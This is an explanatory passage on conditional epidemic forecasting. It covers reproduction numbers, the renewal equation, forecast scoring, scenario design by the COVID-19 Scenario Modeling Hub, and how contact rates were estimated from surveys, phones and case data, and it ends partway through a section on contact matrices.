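# Conditional epidemic forecasts: when a stable trend in contact rates supports predictions several weeks ahead

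## What a conditional forecast is and how epidemics grow

A conditional epidemic forecast predicts how many people will catch a disease, enter hospital or die of it if stated assumptions hold. The assumptions usually concern how often people meet, how the season affects transmission, and how infectious the pathogen is. Hospitals use these forecasts to plan beds and staff, and governments use them to weigh restrictions. During the COVID-19 pandemic, they also appeared in press briefings and on front pages, often without the assumptions.

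Suppose a region has 1,000 hospital admissions a week, and its epidemiologist writes, "If contacts stay at this month's level, weekly admissions will halve in four weeks." This is a claim about how admissions depend on contacts. If contacts stay level and weekly admissions are still 950 four weeks later, the forecast was wrong. The epidemiologist hasn't predicted whether contacts will stay level, or how many admissions there will be if they don't. If schools reopen, people meet more and admissions climb to 1,700, the forecast may still be true. The predicted halving also depends on unstated assumptions about the weather, the variant in circulation and the share of people with immunity, all of which affect admissions.

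### Forecasts, projections and scenarios

An unconditional forecast predicts what will happen, without an "if", so its range has to be wide enough to allow for changes in contacts. A scenario is one complete set of assumptions, and modellers usually publish several side by side. The US CDC's *Practical Modeling Concepts for Public Health Video 6* (2026) presents scenario models as answers to "what if" questions, such as what would happen if vaccine coverage were better or worse.

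Modellers differ in how they use the word "projection". In *Predictive Modeling to Support Public Health*, the American statistician Ray (2021) uses "scenario projection" for any prediction of what would happen under specified conditions, which makes it a synonym for conditional forecast. Italian modellers use the word more narrowly. In *Forecasts, scenarios, projections*, a note by the research institute Fondazione Bruno Kessler and Italy's national health institute, a projection is the single scenario in which the quantities that drive the epidemic do not change. Others call this a status-quo projection. Italy's weekly monitoring included 30-day projections of hospital bed use on that basis. The two institutes insisted that nobody should read these as short-term forecasts, except over a period so short that no substantial change is likely. Much of the practical difficulty is in deciding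 how long that period is.

In early April 2020 the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), a research centre in Seattle whose model the White House had cited, projected about 60,000 American deaths in the first wave of Covid-19. IHME assumed that every state would close schools and non-essential businesses and order people to stay at home within a week, and keep those rules until 30 May. Many states did not, and by the end of May 107,000 people had died. Critics declared the model a failure. The philosopher Schroeder (2021) replied in *How to Interpret Covid-19 Predictions* that they had mistaken a conditional projection for a forecast. The heading on the model's website included the words "assuming full social distancing through May 2020", so the figure was close to a best case, and a higher death toll in a country that had not met the condition could not refute it.

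Some evidence counts against Schroeder's view, as Schroeder, who has worked with IHME's director, concedes. The director, Christopher Murray, told a reporter "We were willing to make a forecast", and IHME offered the numbers to hospitals preparing for a surge of patients. A hospital buying ventilators needs to know how many patients will come, not how many would come under rules that its state may never adopt. It is probably fairest to say that IHME calculated conditional forecasts but did not consistently present them as conditional, a difference that a chart alone does not show.

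People may mistake epidemic models for forecasts partly because the prediction they meet every day is the weather forecast, as Kucharski points out in *Why do people assume all models are forecasts?*. Carrying an umbrella does not change the chance of rain, but people who see an alarming epidemic curve may stay at home, so that the assumption behind the curve no longer holds. Gerlee, Thorén and Saxne Jöud (2024), in *Evaluation and communication of pandemic scenarios*, note that governments published some projections in spring 2020 to change behaviour in this way.

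The same commentary raises a more basic objection to the distinction, that every forecast is conditional on something because all models contain assumptions. Runge, Shea and colleagues (2024), in *Scenario design for infectious disease projections*, accept this but distinguish forecasts from scenario projections by how they treat uncertainty about the assumptions. A forecaster tries to include that uncertainty in the forecast, whereas someone making a scenario projection fixes a few conditions and gives no probability that they will occur. Howerton and Lessler (2025), in *Assessing model error in counterfactual worlds*, make the same distinction, saying that a forecast has to cover every value the uncertain condition might take, while a projection covers one.

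For the region with 1,000 weekly admissions, the epidemiologist might add a second scenario in which contacts rise by a quarter and admissions reach about 1,700. Each scenario can have a fairly narrow range, around 500 if contacts stay level and around 1,700 if they rise. If the epidemiologist judges that contacts have a 70 per cent chance of staying level and a 30 per cent chance of rising, weighting the scenarios by those probabilities gives an unconditional forecast. Its 90 per cent interval has to stretch from below 500 to above 1,700. Runge and colleagues describe this way of turning scenarios into a forecast, and add that the scenarios must together span the important uncertainties. A forecaster who holds transmission constant and draws the interval only from noise in the data has made a conditional forecast, even if it is labelled otherwise.

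### From contacts to the reproduction number

To get from "contacts stay level" to "admissions halve", an epidemiologist has to multiply several quantities. The first is the contact rate, the average number of contacts per person per day that could pass on the infection. Suppose it is 8, and such a contact has a 4 per cent chance of infecting a susceptible person. Multiplying the two gives the transmission rate, 0.32 per day, which is the number of people one infectious person would infect each day if everybody were susceptible. If only 55 per cent are susceptible, the number falls to 0.176 a day, or 0.88 over five infectious days.

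This last figure is the reproduction number, R, the average number of people one infected person infects under the conditions of the moment. Gostic, McGough and colleagues (2020), in *Practical considerations for measuring the effective reproductive number, Rt*, write it as

R = transmission rate × susceptible share × days infectious.

Bouros, Thompson and colleagues (2025) group the factors differently in *The time-dependent reproduction number for epidemics in heterogeneous populations*. They multiply all the contacts a person makes while infected (here 40) by the chance that each one leads to an infection (here 2.2 per cent), which again gives 0.88. An epidemic eventually grows if this number is above 1, and it shrinks if the number is below 1.

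R is itself conditional. Bouros and colleagues define it as the number of infections a person would cause if transmission conditions stayed the same. The number a person actually causes can differ. Suppose someone is infected two days before a lockdown that cuts R from 1.10 to 0.88, and becomes infectious on the third day. R was 1.10 on the day of infection, but all of this person's onward infections happen under lockdown, and such people cause 0.88 infections on average. In the terms used by Gostic and colleagues, 1.10 is the instantaneous reproductive number for the day of infection, and 0.88 is the case reproductive number. Real-time work relies on the instantaneous number because it is the only one of the two that can be estimated from data already available.

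Contacts, season and pathogen all act through the same product. More meetings raise the contact rate. Cold weather may raise the chance of infection per contact, or drive people indoors and raise the number of risky contacts. A more infectious variant also raises the chance per contact, while immunity lowers the susceptible share. Because the factors multiply, two changes can cancel. If contacts rise from 8 to 10 a day in early summer while warmer weather cuts the infection chance from 4 to 3.2 per cent, the transmission rate stays at 0.32 and R stays at 0.88. An analyst with only case counts cannot detect either change. When the weather turns and the infection chance returns to 4 per cent, R jumps to 1.10 even though contacts have not changed since June. A steady R is therefore weaker evidence of stability than it looks, but it is much stronger when separate measurements show that contacts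 are steady too.

For the same reason, assuming that contacts stay level is different from assuming that R stays level. If contacts hold at 8 a day but new infections reduce the susceptible share from 55 to 50 per cent, R falls from 0.88 to 0.80. Epidemiologists call this effect susceptible depletion.

The average contact rate can be misleading too. Suppose half the population has 4 contacts a day and the other half has 12. The average is still 8, but the people with 12 are more likely to catch the infection and then have more chances to pass it on. If people mix at random in proportion to their contacts, the typical infected person has 10 contacts a day, and R is 1.10. Bouros and colleagues derive the general version of this calculation, in which R depends on how many contacts each group has with each other group.

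### Growth rate, generation interval and the renewal equation

R measures growth per infected person, not per day. An R of 2 means that infections double with each round of transmission, whether a round takes three days or three weeks. The speed of growth also depends on the generation interval, the time between a person's infection and the infections that person causes. The growth rate, r, is the proportional change in new infections per day, and it is negative when the epidemic shrinks. If new infections halve in four weeks, r is about −0.025, a fall of about 2.5 per cent each day.

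The renewal equation connects these quantities. In the form that Parag, Thompson and Donnelly (2022), in *Are epidemic growth rates more informative than reproduction numbers?*, give,

expected new infections today = R × (w₁ × infections 1 day ago + w₂ × infections 2 days ago + …).

Each weight w is the probability that a generation interval lasts that many days, and the weights add up to 1. The bracketed term is the total infectiousness today from past infections, and multiplying it by R gives today's new infections. Dividing today's infections by the bracketed term gives the estimator of R that Gostic and colleagues recommend for real-time use.

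Suppose that people are infectious from the third to the seventh day after infection, equally on each day. The five weights are then 0.2 each, and the mean generation interval is five days. If there were 1,190, 1,160, 1,130, 1,100 and 1,070 new infections on the days from seven to three days ago, the bracketed sum in the equation is their average, 1,130. With R at 0.88, there will be about 994 new infections today. If contacts were a quarter higher, R would be 1.10 and there would be 1,243. The forecaster can do the same calculation for tomorrow and the day after using only infections that have already happened. After that, the forecaster has to use predicted infections in the equation, and any error in R starts to compound.

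Four weeks is 5.6 generations of five days. Multiplying by 0.88 that many times leaves 49 per cent of the starting level, which matches the epidemiologist's "halve". Multiplying by 1.10 instead gives 170 per cent, or the 1,700 admissions in the second scenario. That figure is rough because it ignores the delay between infection and hospital admission. So a 25 per cent rise in contacts turns an epidemic that would halve into one that grows by more than two thirds. Also, 5.6 generations is a long time to forecast ahead. Sherratt, Srivastava and colleagues (2024), in *Characterising information gains and losses when collecting multiple epidemic model outputs*, say forecasts are reliable for a few generations of transmission at best, because behaviour, policy and variants change in ways that modellers leave out.

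To extend the present case curve, a forecaster needs only the growth rate r, which can be read off the slope of the smoothed curve. Estimating R also requires a generation interval. Parag and colleagues simulated an epidemic with Ebola's timing and then analysed it with a mean generation interval that was a third too short. Their estimates of R shifted, but the growth rate they derived from those estimates hardly changed.

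The growth rate r alone is not enough to work out what a change in contacts would do. If every generation interval has the same length T, then the reproduction number is R = e^(rT), a formula in *Scenario-driven shifts in future Usutu and West Nile virus outbreak characteristics*, a study of two mosquito-borne infections. Suppose two epidemics have identical case curves, with cases halving every four weeks, but T is five days in the first and fifteen in the second. R is then 0.88 in the first and 0.69 in the second. If contacts then rise by a quarter, R rises to 1.10 in the first epidemic, which starts growing, but only to 0.86 in the second, which keeps shrinking.

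The estimate of R depends on the spread of the generation interval as well as its mean, though mostly when growth is fast. For an epidemic that doubles every three days with a five-day mean interval, equal intervals imply an R of 3.2, while the simplest textbook model, in which intervals vary widely, implies 2.2. For the slow decline above, both methods give 0.88. Contact tracing alone is not enough to establish the interval distribution that models require. In *Intrinsic and realized generation intervals in infectious-disease transmission*, Champredon and Dushoff (2015) distinguish this distribution from those that tracers observe when they follow infections forward or backward in time, and warn that confusing them gives wrong values of R. Control measures can also change the interval. Isolating people once they have symptoms prevents their later transmissions, which shortens the average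 interval.

### Coverage and the weighted interval score

Coverage, a common measure of forecast quality, is the share of later observations that fall inside the forecast's stated interval. If a forecaster issues fifty 95 per cent intervals and 40 of them contain the observed value, coverage is 80 per cent and the intervals were too narrow. *EpiFlow* (2026), a study of forecasting from wastewater, calculates coverage separately for each date, as the proportion of places whose interval contained the observed value. Results from different places on the same date are not independent, however, because a new variant can push them all outside their intervals together.

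High coverage is easy to get by making every interval enormous. The weighted interval score, the usual standard in epidemic forecasting, charges for that. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, build it from the score of a single interval running from l to u:

interval score = (u − l) + (2/α) × (distance by which the observation missed the interval).

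Here α is the probability left outside, 0.2 for an 80 per cent interval. The first term penalises width. The second is zero if the observation fell inside, and the more confident the interval, the heavier the penalty for a miss. The weighted interval score combines K such intervals with the error of the median forecast:

weighted interval score = [½ × (error of the median) + sum of (α/2 × interval score)] ÷ (K + ½).

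A lower score is better, and the score is in the same units as the data. If a forecast has a median of 500 weekly admissions and a single 80 per cent interval of 400 to 650, and 700 people are admitted, the interval score is 250 + 10 × 50 = 750. The weighted score is (½ × 200 + 0.1 × 750) ÷ 1.5, or about 117 admissions. A forecast of 500 with no interval would have scored 200, its absolute error. The table compares this forecast with two others that have the same median, one with a narrower interval and one with a wider interval.

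| 80% interval | Score if 520 arrive | Score if 700 arrive | Score if 1,700 arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 480 to 520 | 9 | 189 | 1,189 |
| 400 to 650 | 23 | 117 | 1,117 |
| 200 to 1,000 | 60 | 120 | 920 |

The COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which gathered American teams' predictions, asked for eleven prediction intervals, from 10 to 98 per cent, plus the median. The score is measured in admissions or deaths, so large epidemics produce large scores. Analysts therefore often report a relative score, where a value below 1 means the forecast did better than a simple baseline model, or score the logarithms of the counts, as Sherratt and colleagues did.

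By design, the weighted interval score gives credit for being close even when a forecast misses badly. Bracher and colleagues compare two forecasts, one centred on 60 cases and one on 80 with a tighter spread, when 190 occur. The second was the more useful warning for a hospital counting beds, but the older logarithmic score, which depends only on the probability given to the exact outcome, slightly favours the first because its tail is fatter. The weighted interval score, where lower is better, favours the second, by 88.9 to 105.3 in the figures that Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2022) supplied in *Correction*.

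Neither measure accounts for the conditions attached to a forecast. All three forecasts score very poorly in the last column of the table, even though 1,700 is what the epidemiologist expected if contacts rose by a quarter. Howerton and Lessler distinguish two possible causes of such an error. Scenario deviation means that the assumed conditions did not occur, while model miscalibration means that the prediction would have been wrong even if they had. The two errors can also offset each other, so that a faulty model with a false assumption produces the right number.

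## Writing down the assumptions

To tell these two errors apart, we have to check whether the assumed conditions occurred, and vague wording can make that impossible. "If contacts stay at this month's level" doesn't specify which contacts count, who measures them, or how much they can rise before the assumption fails. A checkable assumption specifies the quantity, its level or path over time, the place, the dates, the data source, and the value at which the assumption counts as broken.

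### An assumption that somebody can check

For the region with 1,000 weekly admissions, the epidemiologist might write the three lines below. Each applies to the whole region for the four weeks from 5 October to 1 November 2026.

| | Quantity | Assumed level | Data source | Broken if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Contacts per person per day that could pass on the infection | Stays at 8 | Health agency's weekly contact survey | The average over the period is above 8.6 or below 7.6 |
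| Season | Mean outdoor temperature | Stays near September's 13 °C | Regional weather station | Any weekly mean is below 10 °C |
| Pathogen | Share of sequenced samples from variants new since September | Stays below 5% | Public health laboratory's weekly report | The share passes 10% in any week |

The limits on contacts come from the forecast, which was for about 490 admissions in the fourth week, with an 80 per cent interval of 400 to 650. CDC's *Scenario Modeling Methods* puts one week between infection and admission for COVID-19, which leaves three weeks, or 4.2 generations of five days, in which a change in contacts can affect that figure. If contacts average 7 per cent more than assumed, about 8.6 a day, R is 7 per cent higher in every generation. Over 4.2 generations, this multiplies expected admissions by about 1.33, raising them to 650, the top of the interval. If an epidemiologist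 kept the original assumption until contacts reached 10 a day, the forecast would still be 490 when the same model gives 1,250. If the survey is too noisy to detect a 7 per cent change, the forecast needs a wider interval.

The limit for the pathogen can be calculated in a similar way. A variant that is 50 per cent more transmissible raises the average R by 5 per cent when it causes a tenth of infections and by 25 per cent when it causes half of them. *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response* (2023) treated a set of projections as invalid once an unanticipated variant reached 50 per cent of infections nationally. This rule is reasonable for deciding afterwards which weeks of a six-month projection to score, but it would be much too late as a warning during a four-week forecast, because R in the region would already have risen from 0.88 to 1.10.

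The assumption about season is the weakest of the three. Temperature is easy to look up, but it is only a proxy for the chance of infection per contact, which nobody measures directly, so the 10 °C limit is a judgement.

Modellers can easily write an assumption about a quantity that nobody records. *Modeling of Future COVID-19 Cases, Hospitalizations, and Deaths* (Borchering, Viboud and colleagues, 2021) describes an example from the fourth round of projections by the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub, a collaboration of American modelling teams that began in December 2020. Six teams each estimated how closely Americans were keeping to distancing and masking in March 2021, then lowered that level in a straight line until it was either 50 or 80 per cent lower in September. The assumption specifies a path, a place and dates, but the starting level was each team's own estimate, and no shared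 dataset could show later whether adherence had halved.

The Hub's evaluation could compare only 19 of 28 scenario assumptions with data. It could not assess behaviour in three rounds or the immune escape of new variants in four. Vaccination was much easier to assess because health agencies count doses. Runge and colleagues suggest considering later evaluation when choosing what to vary, and preferring quantities that can eventually be measured.

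In its two COVID-19 scenarios for the winter of 2026–27, CDC assumes that 33.5 per cent of people aged 65 and over will be vaccinated, a figure that anyone can check next spring. One scenario also assumes that no variant with "significant" immune escape will emerge, which is harder to check because CDC does not define "significant".

A similar assumption held in the previous winter, but the projection was still too high. According to CDC's *2025-2026 Respiratory Disease Season Outlook Evaluation*, no new immune-escape variant had reached high levels by May 2026. COVID-19 admissions peaked at 2.0 per 100,000 people a week, while CDC had expected a peak similar to or higher than the previous season's 4.2. CDC's possible explanations include immunity from a large summer wave, milder disease and less complete reporting by hospitals. Writing down an assumption about each of these, with a data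 source and a limit, would have made it easier to find out which one was responsible.

### Status quo, scheduled change or several scenarios

The simplest choice is to assume that the status quo will continue. A forecaster who knows that schools will reopen on a certain date can include that change instead, and one who is unsure what will happen can project several scenarios. The table shows weekly admissions in the region under three assumptions, calculated with a one-week delay between infection and admission and without accounting for the shrinking number of people still susceptible.

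| Assumption | After 2 weeks | After 4 weeks | After 26 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contacts stay at 8 a day | 700 | 490 | 10 |
| Contacts rise to 10 when schools reopen on 19 October | 700 | 670 | 12,600 |
| Contacts rise to 10 on 5 October | 960 | 1,250 | 23,500 |

At two weeks, the status-quo assumption is usually good enough. Many of the people who will enter hospital are already infected, and a reopening two weeks away makes no difference. A sudden rise in contacts would matter, but a forecaster with no sign of one gains little from projecting it. Designing scenarios also takes time. Runge and colleagues found that the Hub took between 3 and 86 days to settle a design, with a median of 32.5. One epidemiologist can work faster than a committee of modellers and agencies, but even a week of design uses up half the period that a two-week forecast covers.

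By four weeks, a forecast that leaves out a known reopening is too low by more than a quarter. The reopening date is easy to check, but its effect on contacts is a separate assumption and needs its own line. Schools might open on 19 October as planned, and contacts might then rise to 9 a day or to 11. Governments also postpone reopenings, as England's did in 2021. If no change is scheduled, a status-quo assumption can still work four weeks ahead, provided separate evidence shows that contacts are stable. Where that evidence is weak, the gap between 490 and 1,250 is a good reason to publish a second scenario.

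Modellers sometimes leave out a scheduled event on purpose. CDC's *2026 COVID-19 Summer Outlook* (2026) did not model the football World Cup, which the United States was co-hosting, because its effect on social mixing was uncertain. CDC judged that the outlook's wide intervals probably covered a modest increase. Leaving the event out is defensible for a projection of national admissions over several months. A hospital near a stadium would have more reason to include it in a four-week forecast.

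None of the figures in the six-month column is credible, because they assume that R stays constant for 36 generations. The Scenario Modeling Hub (2024) says it exists because even the best models struggle to forecast an emerging infection more than three or four weeks ahead, while many policy decisions need projections covering months.

A status-quo assumption is still useful at six months as one scenario among several. Borchering and colleagues describe low-vaccination scenarios in which vaccination continued at the pace of late March 2021, and high-vaccination scenarios that used manufacturers' published capacity. The RSV Scenario Modeling Hub, which covers respiratory syncytial virus, a common cause of serious lung infections in infants, had four scenarios that included new vaccines and antibodies. It added a fifth with only existing protection to show what the new products would change.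 Scenarios can also cover scheduled changes, as in the COVID-19 Hub's fifteenth round, which compared earlier and later dates for a booster campaign.

### The 2 by 2 design

In nearly all of the Hub's early rounds, the organisers picked two drivers of the epidemic, such as vaccination and the properties of a new variant, and gave each a low and a high level. Combining the levels produced four scenarios. When a driver was uncertain, they aimed to choose levels on either side of its future value.

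The seventh round, in July 2021, is a good example. The Delta variant had just become dominant in the United States, and vaccination was slowing. Truelove, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Projected resurgence of COVID-19 in the United States in July—December 2021*, report how nine teams projected cases, hospital admissions and deaths for the next six months in these four scenarios:

| | Delta 40% more transmissible than Alpha | Delta 60% more transmissible than Alpha |
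|---|---|---|
| **Vaccination levels off at 80%** | Much smaller wave | Peak of 349,000 cases a week |
| **Vaccination levels off at 70%** | Much smaller wave | Peak of 414,000 cases a week |

The vaccination percentages are the shares of people aged 12 and over vaccinated by the end of December. The organisers took both from surveys of whether people intended to get vaccinated, using national estimates by a research group at Carnegie Mellon University for the 80 per cent figure and the lowest county-level estimate in a Census Bureau survey for the 70 per cent figure. Delta replaced the Alpha variant, and most estimates of its advantage over Alpha were closest to the 60 per cent figure.

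Comparing the two rows gives the effect of vaccination with the variant held fixed. If Delta was 60 per cent more transmissible, raising coverage from 70 to 80 per cent would prevent about 21,000 deaths over the six months, or 22 per cent. In the right-hand column, the organisers assumed both a more transmissible variant and lower vaccine effectiveness (85 per cent after two doses, instead of 90), so comparing the columns gives the combined effect of the two changes.

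The Hub often bundled assumptions in this way to keep the number of scenarios down. In the second round, two levels for each of three policies would have made eight combinations, and the organisers kept only the most optimistic and the most pessimistic. When assumptions are bundled, nobody can separate their effects afterwards.

The spacing between levels is another compromise. Runge and colleagues point out that widely spaced levels make the difference between scenarios easier to see and cover more possible futures. Closer levels make interpolation more reasonable, so a reader who expects 75 per cent coverage can take a value about halfway between the projections for 70 and 80 per cent.

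Scenarios that bracket the true value of a driver can still miss the size of the epidemic. Later estimates of Delta's transmissibility mostly fell between the two assumed levels, but the real wave was far larger than the median projection in any of the four scenarios. Actual vaccination coverage was above both assumed levels, which should have made the wave smaller. One likely reason for the miss is that eight of the nine teams assumed that immunity would not wane. The scenarios did not vary this assumption, so it caused an error in the same direction in all four. Each team had also made its own assumptions about distancing and masking. Anyone judging a set of scenarios should therefore examine the assumptions that stay the same as closely as those that vary.

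### Six purposes

The contents of the 2 by 2 table depend on what the reader wants to know. Runge and colleagues distinguished six purposes and retrospectively classified the Hub's first 17 rounds by them.

| Purpose | What varies | How to choose the levels | Hub rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision making | Interventions | The options under consideration | 3 |
| Sensitivity analysis | Uncertain quantities | The ends of an 80 to 95% confidence interval | 1 |
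| Situational awareness | Uncertain quantities | The same, to show planners what may be coming | 6 |
| Horizon scanning | Uncertain quantities | Plausible extremes, including ones without precedent | 1 |
| Forecasting | Uncertain quantities | Values that together cover the uncertainty, each with a probability | 0 |
| Value of information | An intervention and an uncertain quantity | The options, each combined with plausible values | 6 |

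A value-of-information design tests whether resolving an unknown would change the decision. Suppose the region's government is considering reopening schools a month late, and a new variant may be 20 or 60 per cent more transmissible. Laboratory results are worth waiting for if delay is the better choice only at 60 per cent, but not if it is better in both cases. Runge and colleagues regard this design as the most important for decision makers. In the six Hub rounds that used it, however, the preferred intervention never changed with the uncertain quantity. They call this a relief for decision makers, but also ask whether the organisers had picked the uncertainties that mattered most.

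The purpose depends on the reader. In spring 2021 CDC was deciding how strongly to promote vaccination and distancing, so it could use the fourth round to compare decisions. A hospital administrator had no control over either and could use the same four projections only to prepare. The classification can also change over time. Runge and colleagues treat vaccination as a decision in the first four rounds and as an uncertainty in the fifth, because by May 2021 health agencies seemed resigned to whatever people chose to do.

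The region's hospitals need to know how many beds to staff in November. Scenarios that cover a plausible range of contacts under the policy the government has adopted are more useful to them than a comparison of two school policies. If the hospitals want a single range to plan by, they need a forecast, which requires assigning probabilities to the scenarios.

### Whether scenarios should carry probabilities

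Epidemic modellers usually don't assign probabilities to their assumptions, just as climate scientists usually don't assign them to emissions pathways. This makes sense for assumptions about interventions, because a government using projections to decide whether to reopen schools gains nothing from an estimate of how likely it is to reopen them.

For uncertain quantities, the reasons for leaving out probabilities are more technical. Vaccination coverage will almost never level off at exactly 70 per cent, so that scenario has a probability close to zero. To give it a useful probability, a modeller has to let it stand for a range, such as all values below 75 per cent, and the projection for 70 may represent that range badly. Weighting the scenarios also doesn't help if they all miss what happens. In the Hub's seventh round, reported cases exceeded the 95 per cent intervals of all four scenarios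 for the first nine weeks, so no weighting of the four would have produced a good forecast, and attaching probabilities would only have made the result look more complete than it was. Borchering and colleagues say that their projections were meant to bound plausible outcomes and "should not be considered forecasts of the most likely outcome".

The objection is that readers need a likelihood to act on. If modellers do not provide one, readers will supply their own or treat the worst case as the prediction. They may equally choose the best case, as happened with IHME's 60,000 deaths. Modellers encourage this when they hint at likelihood in words. In its eighteenth round, in 2024, the Scenario Modeling Hub called one of six scenarios "our worst case", with 931,000 hospital admissions over a year, and another "the best case", with 550,000. In its summary, the Hub gave most prominence to a projection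 of 814,000, made under conditions "similar to the 2023-24 season". Many readers will conclude that the modellers expect 814,000. They may be right, but the Hub gave no probability that anyone could later check.

Runge and colleagues leave open whether badly designed scenarios can mislead decision makers, and how best to explain that a scenario is not a forecast. The objection seems strong enough to justify giving probabilities for uncertain conditions when readers, such as hospitals, have to prepare for a single future. Such probabilities exist for at least some conditions. In *Respiratory Outlook Update October 2025* (2025), forecasters on Metaculus, a website that collects predictions, put a 30 per cent probability on influenza peaking in February or March and also predicted vaccination coverage.

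Publishing each scenario with its probability is better than merging the scenarios into one number. With the earlier chances of 70 per cent for level contacts and 30 per cent for a rise, the weighted average for the fourth week is about 720 admissions, which is not close to the projection in either scenario. Separate projections also let a reader who disagrees with the 30 per cent use a different probability.

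Forecasters can then update the probabilities as evidence arrives, without running new projections. Suppose the first week's survey finds 9.6 contacts a day, a result that is four times as likely if contacts have risen as if they have not. By Bayes' rule, the odds of a rise go from 30:70 to 120:70, which is a probability of 63 per cent. The hospitals can start preparing for 1,250 admissions while the weekly count is still falling.

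## Estimating present and future contact rates

Before acting on that survey, the hospitals need to know how far they can trust its figure of 9.6 contacts a day. People may be meeting more, or the week's sample may happen to include more shop assistants than usual. The forecaster also needs a figure for the weeks ahead, which no survey can measure.

### Surveys, phones and case counts

During the COVID-19 pandemic, epidemiologists estimated present contacts in four main ways.

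| Source | What it measures | Delay | Typical bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated survey | People met the day before, with their ages and the setting | About a week | Misses people who don't answer online surveys; participants forget contacts |
| Phone mobility | Movement, or visits to shops, workplaces and stations | 2 to 10 days | Counts movement that involves no contact |
| Phone proximity | Pairs of phones close together | One day at best | Misses people without the right apps; ignores masks and ventilation |
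| Case data | Contacts, infection chance and susceptible share combined | A week or more | Changes in testing look like changes in contacts |

The best-known survey, CoMix, began in the UK on 24 March 2020, the day after the government announced the first lockdown. Participants listed everyone they had touched or exchanged at least a few words with in person the previous day. Jarvis, Van Zandvoort and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying the impact of physical distance measures on the transmission of COVID-19*, found that adults averaged 2.8 contacts a day, down from 10.8 in POLYMOD, a similar survey from 2005–06. Reported cases were still rising when they had this result, because infected people take days to fall ill and longer to reach hospital.

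*Changes in social contacts in England during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Gimma, Munday and colleagues, 2022) analyses the survey's first year, in which almost 20,000 people in England took part. Two panels answered in alternate weeks, so each estimate averages two weeks and blurs sudden changes. For adults under 60, the 95 per cent confidence interval extended about 5 per cent either side of the highest average (4.93 contacts) and about 8 per cent either side of the lowest (2.39). Even a national survey of this size could therefore barely detect the 7 per cent rise that would violate the region's assumption.

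A constant bias in reported contacts does little harm, because forecasters mainly need the week-to-week change. If participants always forget a fifth of their contacts, the ratio between two weeks is still right. A change in who answers is more serious, and CoMix replaced its whole panel in August 2020. Gimma and colleagues counted anyone who reported more than 50 contacts as having 50, partly because this limit gave the closest match between contacts and separate estimates of R. That probably made the survey more useful for forecasting but a little less independent of the epidemic data.

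Phone location data can measure proximity without surveys. Crawford, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of close interpersonal contact on COVID-19 incidence*, bought data from about 790,000 devices in Connecticut, equal to about 22 per cent of the state's population. For each pair of stationary phones near each other, they calculated the probability that the phones were within six feet, allowing for the error in each position. They added up these probabilities to get a daily contact rate for each town. The method leaves out contacts at home, misses many on buses and trains, and can count neighbours on different floors as meeting.

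The NHS COVID-19 app for England and Wales used Bluetooth instead, and counted the contacts of users who had just tested positive. It also showed what share of those contacts later tested positive. Kendall, Ferretti and colleagues (2024) used these data in *Drivers of epidemic dynamics in real time from daily digital COVID-19 measurements* to split R into a contact rate and a chance of infection per contact. They report that the contact data arrived the next day and that their estimate of R was available at least five days before others. Through most of 2021 contacts drove the changes in R, but after the Omicron variant arrived the main driver was the chance of infection. A contact survey alone would have missed this switch. The method depends on people taking tests and reporting the results, and the team did not know at the time whether the daily signal was reliable.

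The app's data also showed that transmission depends on how long contacts last, which a simple count of contacts leaves out. Contacts lasting more than eight hours in a day made up 6 per cent of the total but 39 per cent of transmissions. Those under half an hour made up 48 per cent of contacts but only 12 per cent of transmissions, so a contact in the longer group was about 26 times as likely to lead to infection as one in the shorter group. On Christmas Day 2021, people had few contacts but spent long hours indoors with them, and transmission peaked.

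A forecaster can estimate R from case data and treat a change in R as a change in contact rates. This needs no survey, but it is slow. In *Evaluating the use of social contact data to produce age-specific short-term forecasts*, Munday, Abbott and colleagues (2023) allow seven days between infection and a positive swab, and the latest counts are incomplete because laboratories are still processing tests. Hospital admissions come later still. If a government starts testing more teenagers, their reported cases rise even if their contact rates haven't changed. Contact rates inferred from cases also can't provide independent evidence that a trend in cases will last, because both come from the same counts.

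### Why mobility lost its link to transmission

In spring 2020 mobility data looked like a good compromise. Apple published its figures within two to four days and Google within seven to ten, for dozens of countries. Nouvellet, Bhatia and colleagues (2021), in *Reduction in mobility and COVID-19 transmission*, used deaths in 52 countries to fit the equation

log R = log R₀ − β × (1 − mobility).

Here mobility is a fraction of its pre-pandemic level, R₀ is the reproduction number (R) at full mobility, and β measures how strongly R falls when people move less. In 42 of the countries, the model fitted substantially better if R₀ and β changed partway through, typically as governments relaxed strict controls. Mobility explained a median of 74 per cent of the variation in R before the change and 30 per cent afterwards.

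In the UK, mobility at first had to fall by 43 per cent to bring R below 1, but later a fall of 18 per cent was enough. If mobility was 30 per cent below normal in the summer of 2020, a forecaster using the spring relationship between mobility and R would have predicted a growing epidemic when the later relationship implied a shrinking one.

The most likely explanation is that people went out again but kept their distance. Crawford and colleagues found that most mobility measures in Connecticut were back near their starting level by early July 2020, while their measure of close contact rose only slowly until the end of August. Masks probably contributed too. Gimma and colleagues found that among English adults under 60 who met people outside their household, about 12 per cent wore a mask in late March 2020 and at least 73 per cent did from August. Masks lower the chance of infection per contact,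 an effect that neither mobility data nor contact counts measure.

*Global and local mobility as a barometer for COVID-19 dynamics* reports that in European countries the lag between mobility and R grew from about 15 days to 30 before the correlation disappeared.

Forecasters can still use mobility data if they keep checking it against survey data on contacts. *Association of tiered restrictions and a second lockdown with COVID-19 deaths*, a modelling study of England, measured how Google's mobility data related to contacts reported in the CoMix survey, then used the mobility data, which was available sooner, to predict changes in transmission. The survey has to continue so that forecasters can detect when the relationship changes again.

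### From a contact matrix to a change in R

A survey that records ages also shows which age groups meet each other. Epidemiologists arrange the answers in a contact matrix, with a row for each age group of participants and a column for each age group of the people they met. Suppose that a fifth of the region's people are children and that schools are closed.

| Daily contacts | With children | With adults | Total |
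|---|---|---|---|
| Each child | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Each adult | 1 | 7 | 8 |

There are four adults for every child, so if each child has 4 contacts with adults, each adult has an average of 1 contact with a child. Suppose schools reopen and each child's contacts with other children rise from 4 to 10, while everything else stays the same. The population average rises by 15 per cent, from 8 to 9.2.

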